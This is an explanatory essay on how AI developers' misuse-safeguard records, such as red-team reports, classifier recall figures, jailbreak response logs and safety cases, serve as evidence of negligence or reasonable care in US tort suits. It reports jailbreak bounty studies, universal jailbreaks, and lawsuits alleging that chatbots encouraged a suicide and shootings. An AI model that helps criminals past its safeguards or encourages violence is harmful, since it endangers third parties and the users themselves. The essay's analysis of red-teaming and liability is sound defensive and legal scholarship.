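# Records of AI misuse safeguards as evidence of reasonable care in lawsuits

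## What a court asks when someone misuses an AI model

When a person uses an AI model to commit a crime, the victim can sue the criminal and may also sue the company that built the model. Criminals are often hard to find and seldom able to pay, so the claim against the developer can be the only one worth bringing. The developer will defend itself with records of what it tested before release, how well its filters worked, and how quickly it reacted when somebody got around them. In the United States, the value of those records depends mostly on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, which is largely made by judges and differs from state to state.

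In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that releases a powerful general-purpose model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without effective protection against misuse. Within months, a criminal uses the model to build a sophisticated computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The worm does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have built it without the model, or if the model had had reasonably effective safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law. The case is harder if the company tested the model for misuse, installed safeguards and has the records to prove it, but the criminal got through anyway.

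A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm, and developers usually combine several. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that read what users type, or what the main model writes, and flag or block the harmful part. Account bans shut out users the developer has caught misusing the model. Restricted access limits the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. OpenAI, for instance, has users verify their identity for some high-risk cybersecurity work. Any of these safeguards can fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Red-teaming is testing, ideally done before criminals find the same weaknesses, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail.

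### Duty, breach, causation, damage

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The policy writer Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies unless a law excludes it, and that no law exempts software as such. In a negligence case, the plaintiff, the person who sues, has to establish four things.

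Duty is the obligation to take care, and a judge decides whether it existed. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes duty as a non-issue in most cases, because courts now recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. It can still be an issue in misuse cases, because there is usually no duty to prevent a third party from doing harm. The exceptions are for those who have custody of the wrongdoer or who actively increased the danger, and a victim of the worm will argue that releasing the model increased the danger. Safeguard records matter little to the question of duty unless they show that the developer had already noticed this particular user.

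The records matter most to the question of breach, which is whether the developer failed to take reasonable care. California's standard jury instruction tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, and in practice they will weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. The standard is objective. According to Choi, developers cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, or rely on industry practice if the whole industry lags behind, but they need not have adopted cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Red-team reports, classifier error rates and logs of what the developer did between the first report of a jailbreak and a tested fix are all relevant to breach. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the difference between brittle and robust safeguards as concrete evidence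 of whether a developer met its duty.

To prove causation, a victim must show that the developer's carelessness led to the harm, not only that the criminal used the model. If the fault was a missing classifier, the victim must show that a classifier would have stopped this criminal, and the developer may reply that no extra measure would have. Usage logs can show what the criminal asked for and what the model wrote back. A classifier's measured recall, the share of truly harmful exchanges that it catches, gives some idea of whether the missing safeguard would have mattered. Ramakrishnan points out that causation is harder to prove for the riskier kind of release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log how people use it, but when a developer publishes the model's weights for anybody to download, victims struggle to show that this model was involved at all. Courts can make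 causation somewhat easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

Damage means an actual injury, typically to a body or to property. A damning red-team report doesn't give anyone a claim if no such injury occurred. Courts also often reject claims for purely financial losses, which could matter a good deal in cybercrime. Ramakrishnan notes that this rule might make it harder for a bank customer to recover money that a hacker stole with a model's help.

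### When a crime breaks the chain

Even a careless developer is not liable if the harm was too remote from anything it did. Lawyers call this requirement proximate cause. In misuse cases, the argument is about the criminal's free choice to commit the crime. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat third-party misuse as an intervening cause, which breaks the causal chain between defendant and victim, only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse.

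AI developers have made it hard for themselves to argue that misuse of their models was unforeseeable. In 2023 several of them signed commitments at the White House to red-team their models for misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that, without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". Such warnings explain why the safeguards exist, but a plaintiff can also quote them to show that the developer foresaw the danger. An internal test in which the model wrote working malware would be even stronger evidence.

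Much then depends on how specific the foresight has to be. OpenAI is defending a suit in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. A developer could say the same about almost any individual criminal. But on Choi's reading of the law, a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and "someone will use this to write malware" is a very general prediction. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foresight at this level helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not address the harder problem of how to divide the fault among several parties.

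Jailbreaks complicate the matter because the criminal has defeated a precaution as well as misused a tool. Courts have sometimes held that hijackers of a system are a foreseeable threat. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which is mainly about UK law, Krook (2026) suggests that a developer might argue that a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation. Krook would limit this defence to sophisticated jailbreaks and possibly require the developer to prove that it had sufficient safeguards. This proposal is not settled doctrine, but if courts adopted it, the same red-teaming records would be evidence both on whether the developer was careful and on whether it was responsible for the crime at all.

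Some courts, however, have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or too difficult for courts to administer. Congress went further in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, explains that when someone claims a store should have screened its customers, judges first review whether such a duty should exist, because sending every such claim to a jury would be troubling. Judges have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer holds a licence. A court could reason the same way about AI. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he expects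 that judges may need to limit the duty in many settings. If a judge rules that the developer had no duty, the case ends without anyone weighing the safeguard records.

### Proof, discovery and settlement

The plaintiff has the burden of proof and must persuade the court that her claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. Formally, the developer does not have to prove that it was careful. Its records hardly matter at first, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

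If the claim survives, discovery begins, and each side can demand the other's documents. This stage is decisive for a victim of misuse because the developer holds nearly all the evidence she needs. She can ask for test results, incident logs and the messages in which staff argued about a launch date, though privilege, which protects certain communications such as those with lawyers, keeps some of this from her. *Operational Agency* describes it as well established in product liability law that a company's internal safety reports are admissible to prove what it knew or could foresee. A developer's records can therefore be used against it as well as in its defence. A report of a weakness that the company then failed to fix may be the plaintiff's best evidence. Proof that the company consciously disregarded a known danger can also bring punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation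 as punishment.

The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, mostly out of public view. In those cases, a developer's safeguard records affect the settlement amount, but there is no ruling for other developers to learn from. When a case does go to trial, lay jurors usually decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and they commonly return a general verdict, which finds for one side without giving reasons. Ramakrishnan observes that a general verdict doesn't separate breach from causation, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of cause. A developer that loses may never learn whether the jury faulted its weak classifier or its slow response to jailbreaks.

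### Claims that do not turn on negligence

Plaintiffs seldom rely on negligence alone. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a California suit, the plaintiff also claims negligent entrustment (carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it) and strict product liability, and demands a jury. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective product. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a "product". A Florida federal trial court held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was one, but other courts have treated software as a service. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, though only parts of product liability are strict in this sense, despite the label. The purest form covers abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that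 bites off your hand. The owner has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Courts have generally refused to apply that rule to defendants who merely sell dangerous things. Where it applies, a record of good safeguards is no defence to the claim for compensation.

### Evidence, presumption or bar

Lawmakers can give a safeguard record any of three legal effects, and most of the policy dispute is over which.

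By default, the record is one piece of evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that even proof that the developer complied with every applicable regulation is ordinarily only evidence of reasonable care. The jury may still find that a careful company would have done more.

A statute could instead create a rebuttable presumption. If the developer's record showed that it had met certain conditions, the court would have to conclude that it took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. By itself, this would change little, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would give real protection only if the statute also required stronger proof than usual to overcome it, or let a judge dismiss the case when the plaintiff had no specific evidence to rebut it.

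The last possibility is a bar to the claim, often called a safe harbor, which makes a developer that meets the stated conditions immune from some or all liability. The dispute is then over whether the developer met those conditions rather than whether its safeguards were good enough, and a judge can often decide that early and without a jury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an existing US immunity, protects online services from many claims over what their users post, without requiring the services to show that they took care. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers text an AI system writes itself.

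### Victims who were not the users

Many of the early suits against chatbot companies concern harm to users rather than harm that users do to others. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the parents of a teenager who killed himself allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. No third party's crime comes between the company's conduct and the injury in such a case, and the dispute is about how the model behaved towards a vulnerable person. The company may also point to its terms of use. Someone whose computers were wrecked by a worm that a criminal made with an AI model never agreed to any terms, but her claim is difficult because the criminal's act came between the company's conduct and her loss.

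People other than the user are now filing many suits. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* describes one over the Florida State shooting, where the gunman's chat records indicate that ChatGPT taught him to operate his weapons. In September 2026, plaintiffs filed 30 more over a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Those filings brought the consumer-harm suits against OpenAI to over 50, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say the company could have prevented the attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). These cases are more like the worm case, but they still differ from it because an allegation that a chatbot encouraged a killer is partly a complaint about the model's own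 conduct, and a classifier's record against jailbreaks may have little bearing on that conduct.

### Four positions

Ramakrishnan and others would have judges and juries weigh safeguard records as evidence under negligence law, which can consider a model's benefits as well as its dangers. The AI policy organisation Fathom thinks lay jurors are badly placed to judge a fast-moving field years later. Those who share that worry would give legal protection to developers whose documented safeguards meet standards that experts set in advance. Weil would make developers pay for certain harms even if their records show they were careful. Sceptics doubt that rewarding documentation would improve safety much under any of these rules, because a company can reduce its exposure to lawsuits without reducing the risk of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues also acknowledge this danger.

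## What records of misuse safeguards contain and what they can prove

Anthropic has published figures on red-teaming, classifier performance and jailbreak response, so much of the public evidence about misuse safeguards is one company's account of its own products.

### Red-team reports

A useful red-team report covers who attacked the system, what they were trying to get from it, how long they spent and how far they got. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives all of this for a system built at Anthropic. The system's classifiers learned from examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The researchers used HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounties (cash rewards for reporting flaws), to invite 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 took an active part. The attackers had ten questions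 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details that a version of the model without safeguards tends to give. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's answer.

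The attackers submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. Their central estimate of the effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it on participants' self-reported hours.

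This is a good result, but a plaintiff's lawyer would have questions about it. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, so it was never a practical product. The researchers then built a more usable version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the traffic than a model with no classifiers. In an automated test, it blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers, but the 183 people never attacked that version. One of their reports on the prototype also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers discounted it because it resulted from a deployment mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (perhaps a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. It is fair to exclude that report from a study of classifiers, but a victim has no reason to care whether the classifier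 or another part of the system failed.

In February 2025 Anthropic put another version online for anyone to attack, this time with eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and that nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. Over the next two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions helped the attackers somewhat, because they got instant automatic grading, which a criminal would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

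*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs with a similar method. It counts a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
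| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production design, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rate falls by almost three quarters from the top row to the bottom, but the counts are tiny. If the production design were as weak as the oldest one, testers would be expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. An expert witness could safely testify that the production design needs only 3.5 percent of the oldest design's computing power, which matters when a jury considers the burden of a precaution. The claim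 that the production design is almost four times as robust would be harder to defend under cross-examination.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design in the third row, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that recorded only the bounty result would have an accurate file that omitted the more important finding, that universal jailbreaks for the design exist.

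A jailbreak that works can still leave the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one and 32 percent under the other. A developer could use such results to argue that the jailbreak gave the criminal little help, which bears on causation. The evidence is uneven, however. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that unguarded answers in the public challenge scored consistently much higher than jailbroken ones, but its table shows this for only seven of the eight questions. On the eighth, the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4.

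Most outsiders see only the system card, a summary that a company publishes with a new model. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports on internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards and explains that the model falls back to an older one, Opus 4.8, when the classifiers detect cybersecurity use. In a later card, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The value of that statement as evidence depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. OpenAI has also disclosed how some of its safeguards work. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, so that a check that uses more compute needs to run only on those.

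### What a clean record proves

Even if all n of a red team's attempts fail, the true success rate could be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 percent, since at any higher success rate n straight failures would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A developer that reports no successes in 300 attempts has therefore ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 1 percent, but a criminal using a script can make a hundred attempts in a morning.

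The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Cunningham and colleagues recorded no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the production design, which by the formula means a success rate of at most 1 in 66,000. The bound is much weaker if each person counts as one attempt. The 183 active participants in the study by Sharma and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, which is compatible with up to 1.6 percent of such people finding one in the same time.

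Neither bound holds against real attackers, because their attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so the chance of success grows with effort. Once a jailbreak works, it usually keeps working until the developer fixes it, and other people can copy it. The formula would have given a very reassuring result at the end of the public challenge's fifth day, but four people cleared all the questions within the next two days. Participants in a bounty programme are also not a random sample of criminals, who may stand to profit from a cyberattack, as Anthropic pointed out when it launched Fable 5. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could collect the reward for answers with half the detail of the unguarded model's, and that they might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

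The hours of skilled work needed to break a safeguard are a less misleading measure than a success rate. By Anthropic's estimate, the four people who cleared the public challenge needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production design took 30 hours to find. These samples are small too, but a juror can understand that a skilled attacker needed most of a working week to break the safeguards, and can compare that with what the criminal in the case stood to gain.

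### What classifiers catch and miss

Even a classifier that is very accurate by ordinary standards can flag mostly harmless exchanges, because dangerous ones are so rare. For example, if a model handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them dangerous, a classifier with 95 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false positive rate catches 95 of the dangerous exchanges and misses five. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 0.94 percent of its flags are correct.

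This arithmetic limits what both misses and flags can prove in court. The five misses do not prove carelessness, because even a very good classifier will miss some. A flag alone is also weak evidence that the developer knew it was dealing with a criminal, at least until a person has read the conversation. Even with better technology, most refusals can be mistaken. The production design that Cunningham and colleagues describe refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. At that rate, the imaginary case would produce 5,000 refusals, of which at most 100, or 2 percent, could be correct.

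A developer can raise recall by setting the classifier to flag more, and a classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall. The 2025 prototype would have refused 4.4 million of the 10 million exchanges. A recall figure therefore proves very little unless the developer also reports the false positive rate, measured on the same version with the same settings. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers it deployed were not the ones that faced large-scale red-teaming. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives, so they might be less robust than the ones tested.

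A classifier's true recall in use is unknown because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges it missed. Developers measure recall on test sets instead, and the result depends heavily on which set they choose. Before release, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6 percent of a public set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and 72.3 percent of a virology test. They blocked 100 percent of the material from the company's own trial of planning a biological attack, and 99.7 percent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. A plaintiff could accurately quote the 64.6 percent figure, and the developer the 99.7 percent figure. Anthropic says the public sets produce low scores because they leave out the most hazardous questions, so the classifiers should let some of the rest through. That is plausible, but it means the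 most relevant figures come from questions the company chose.

An overall figure can also hide a gap in a particular topic. The classifiers in the 2025 studies cover weapons of mass destruction, so their recall is not evidence about cybercrime. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Writing a worm like the one van der Merwe and colleagues imagine is prohibited. Finding software flaws that other widely available models can also find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers let much of it through. Fraud and scams that involve no malware are outside their scope, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. If a criminal used the model to write letters that tricked pensioners out of their savings, the cybersecurity classifiers' recall would be irrelevant, and the argument would be about whether a careful developer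 would have covered fraud as well. False positives also vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in refusals more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic in general.

Languages raise the same problem. Suppose that 95 percent of the test prompts are in English and the classifier catches 98 percent of those, but only 40 percent of the rest. Its overall recall is still 95 percent. Sharma and colleagues translated some of their training examples into other languages to make the classifiers more general, but a court would need a separate recall figure for each language to know whether this had worked for the one the criminal used.

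Another question is whether the classifier was running at all in the product the criminal used. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use models without the real-time classifiers, and it tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across products. It documents the safeguards on other companies' platforms but keeps those documents internal. If its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions while they were down, Anthropic would consider this somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. If an attacker got through during such an outage, the outage log would help the victim's case more than any recall figure.

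Recall per exchange is also a poor guide to protection against a long criminal project, because a universal jailbreak that works on the first step will probably work on the others. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect of multiple steps with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so even weak safeguards would stop nearly everyone. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, and the attacker's chance is probably higher.

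### Jailbreak response logs

Since no classifier stops all misuse, a negligence case may depend on what the developer did after learning of a weakness. A good log records when the report arrived, when staff had judged its severity (triage), when a fix went live, when somebody tested the fix, and whether the weakness came back.

Public accounts seldom include the dates needed to measure how quickly a company responded to a reported weakness. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the response. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, the Commerce Department's Center for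 AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. The post does not give the dates on which Anthropic received the Amazon report and had the new classifier ready, so readers cannot work out the time to triage or the time to fix. The model was also offline for most of the period, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast the company would act while users were still exposed.

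Severity is a matter of judgment, and the parties disagreed about it. During the dispute, Anthropic called the jailbreaks it had seen benign or minor, while the government had considered the matter serious enough for export controls. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. In a lawsuit, this comparison would be evidence about causation as well as severity, since it suggests that a criminal could have got the same help elsewhere.

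To make such judgments more consistent, Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Staff score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily a criminal could find it. The total sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A log entry therefore needs to include the date and the tools that staff used for comparison, or nobody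 will be able to check the score at a trial years later.

When a report turns out to be wrong, the log should show how the company established that. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the published outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. It then reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material in this way. A developer that dismissed the claim without checking its usage data would be in a much weaker position if a victim later sued.

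Anthropic estimated that building a new classifier to fix a weakness takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. A company that can build a classifier within an hour but takes nine days to deploy it will need to explain the delay, and the log should record the reason. Anthropic also tested whether such fixes work against new attacks. It divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. On the later half, the attackers' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. This kind of test is better evidence than a test of the reported technique alone, because a developer that blocks one version of a jailbreak and encounters a similar one a month later has not really fixed the weakness.

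Whether a response was fast enough depends on how quickly a criminal can do damage. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. The company was mainly concerned with weapons projects that need persistent help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak available for a day or two would matter less. Somebody who wants malware might need only an afternoon, so the same record would look much worse in a malware case.

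A company must also still have its logs when somebody asks for them. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If a company deletes ordinary usage logs after a month, a victim who traces a worm to the model in the third month may find that the conversations are gone, unless a classifier flagged them and the company kept flagged conversations longer.

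### Templates for the records

Governments and researchers have published several outlines of what developers should record about their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps and comes with a template. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues that all this is enough.

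Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If a model cannot do anything dangerous, the developer only has to show that. Otherwise, the case has to rely on the safeguards.

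Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one out for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the AI assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm. To support it, the developer measures how many hours red-teamers need to get each further harmful request answered, and then estimates how many criminals would put in that much time. In their model the yearly risk is

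R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant gives the assistant's own contribution. Safeguards work by delay: the attacker needs extra time for every request, so he reaches any given chance of success later, if he has not given up. Say that a project takes 20 days with an unguarded model and safeguards add another 40. If half of all would-be attackers would spend 20 days on it but only one in twenty would spend 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get to the end by 90 percent.

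A court could find this useful because it connects the hours in a red-team report to the probability of harm. A plaintiff's lawyer could also use the example's conditions as a checklist: red-teamers should be more skilled than the attackers the developer expects, earn large sums for breaking the safeguards, and have no other stake, such as shares in the company. But Clymer and colleagues call the example a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the only evidence listed for many of its claims is "expert assessment", which paid experts on each side would dispute at trial. The example assumes a novice attacker with less than $30,000, so it doesn't cover professional criminal gangs. Clymer and colleagues also consider this kind of argument hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

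Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that gives itself a month to correct a dangerous deployment. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak had completely defeated the safeguards, so a month was enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow if attackers could do large-scale harm within days.

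The American guidance is closer to a list of records to keep. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2025 draft numbered AI 800-1 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks developers to record the goal of every red-team exercise, the team's expertise, the resources, access and time it had, and how far it succeeded. It also asks them to document the evidence that each safeguard works, the basis for deciding to release the model, and the process for responding to incidents. Another item is an internal summary of possible limitations of the safeguards, possible deficiencies in the company's risk management and any errors in its disclosures. That summary could be very useful to a plaintiff. A developer might in turn quote the guidance's warning that safeguards are often brittle and that methods for evaluating them are still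 at an early stage.

AI 800-1 is voluntary, and Werner (2024) still called it a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. It could still matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law, since following common practice is not always enough to show reasonable care. On that view, a developer that kept none of the records on NIST's list might have to explain why, even though no statute required them.

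Anthropic filled in such a template for itself in its 2025 safeguards report. The company had promised that its safeguards would make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It interprets this as a duty to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and explicitly rejects a reading that would require complete protection. It then gives reasons why each of seven ways an attacker might still get help, from public jailbreaks to theft of the model, is unlikely or manageable. It concedes that protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. A jury could accept the company's interpretation or think it too generous, but either way it could examine the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the public version and kept the details of the threat models internal, so a plaintiff would want the full text.

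The European Union has gone further towards making such a document routine. Companies sign its 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a model report when they bring a model with "systemic risk" to market. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities behind this label if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The report covers how the developer assessed the risks, what it did to reduce them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer has to update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds, so a serious jailbreak could leave a dated entry in a regulator's files as well as the developer's own.

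## The case for letting juries weigh the records under negligence law

A jury that has read a developer's red-team reports and response logs still has to decide whether the developer did enough. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the form that lawyers and economists now use, the defendant owes the precaution if

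B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of loss that the precaution would remove. Judges seldom read the formula to jurors, but safeguard records supply many of its inputs. Red-team hours and recall bear on P, tests of what the unguarded model can do bear on L, and computing costs and false positive rates bear on B.

### Harmless users are part of the burden

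False positives count towards the burden because harmless users lose something when a model refuses them. Ramakrishnan bases much of the case for negligence on this point. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and empties someone's crypto wallet. Hardly any court would hold the developer liable merely because its model taught well, but strict liability for all misuse would require it.

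Strict liability would also affect ordinary requests. Suppose a user asks for code that could be used to do damage. A strictly liable developer pays if the user does harm with it but captures only a small part of the benefit if the user does something useful, so it has reason to refuse even when the user is probably innocent. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the code was unjustified. Some defenders of strict liability, including Weil, would make up for the lost benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentives about any particular answer, and that nobody is likely to administer a subsidy fine-grained enough to do so.

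The argument is weaker against strict liability that covers only a short list of extreme abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that clear lines are hard to draw, for example between carrying out a cyberattack unaided and finding flaws in sophisticated code. But developers already draw such lines when they decide what their classifiers should block, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, so a legislature could probably draw some too.

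### Judging what the developer did

Most safeguard records describe conduct, including who tested the model, what they found and how staff reacted. Courts are used to judging conduct without understanding every mechanism behind an accident. In negligence cases about car design, they consider the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car model's overall fatality rate. In suits against employers for careless hiring or supervision, they consider evidence such as staff training, without requiring an explanation of how the employee's brain works. Ramakrishnan sees no greater need to explain how a neural network works internally. Choi also favours negligence because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems.

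A product liability claim can direct the jury's attention to the product's design rather than the developer's conduct. One of California's standard instructions on defective design tells jurors to consider the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of an alternative design. That works for a complaint about, for example, the standing instructions that a developer gave its model, but it works badly for a complaint that the developer tested too little or took too long to fix a jailbreak. Ramakrishnan describes a developer whose software flags suspicious use for human staff to review. How much review is enough depends on how good the flags are, and how good the flags need to be depends on how much the staff review. A jury in a negligence case can consider both together, whereas a design claim would single out the software.

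Product liability also developed to protect consumers. Some states call a design defective if it falls short of what consumers expect, but in a misuse case the consumer is the criminal, and the model may have done exactly what he expected. The victim's expectations may not count. If a thief steals a model's weights, product liability doesn't apply at all, because the developer hasn't sold or distributed anything, but negligence law still can. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

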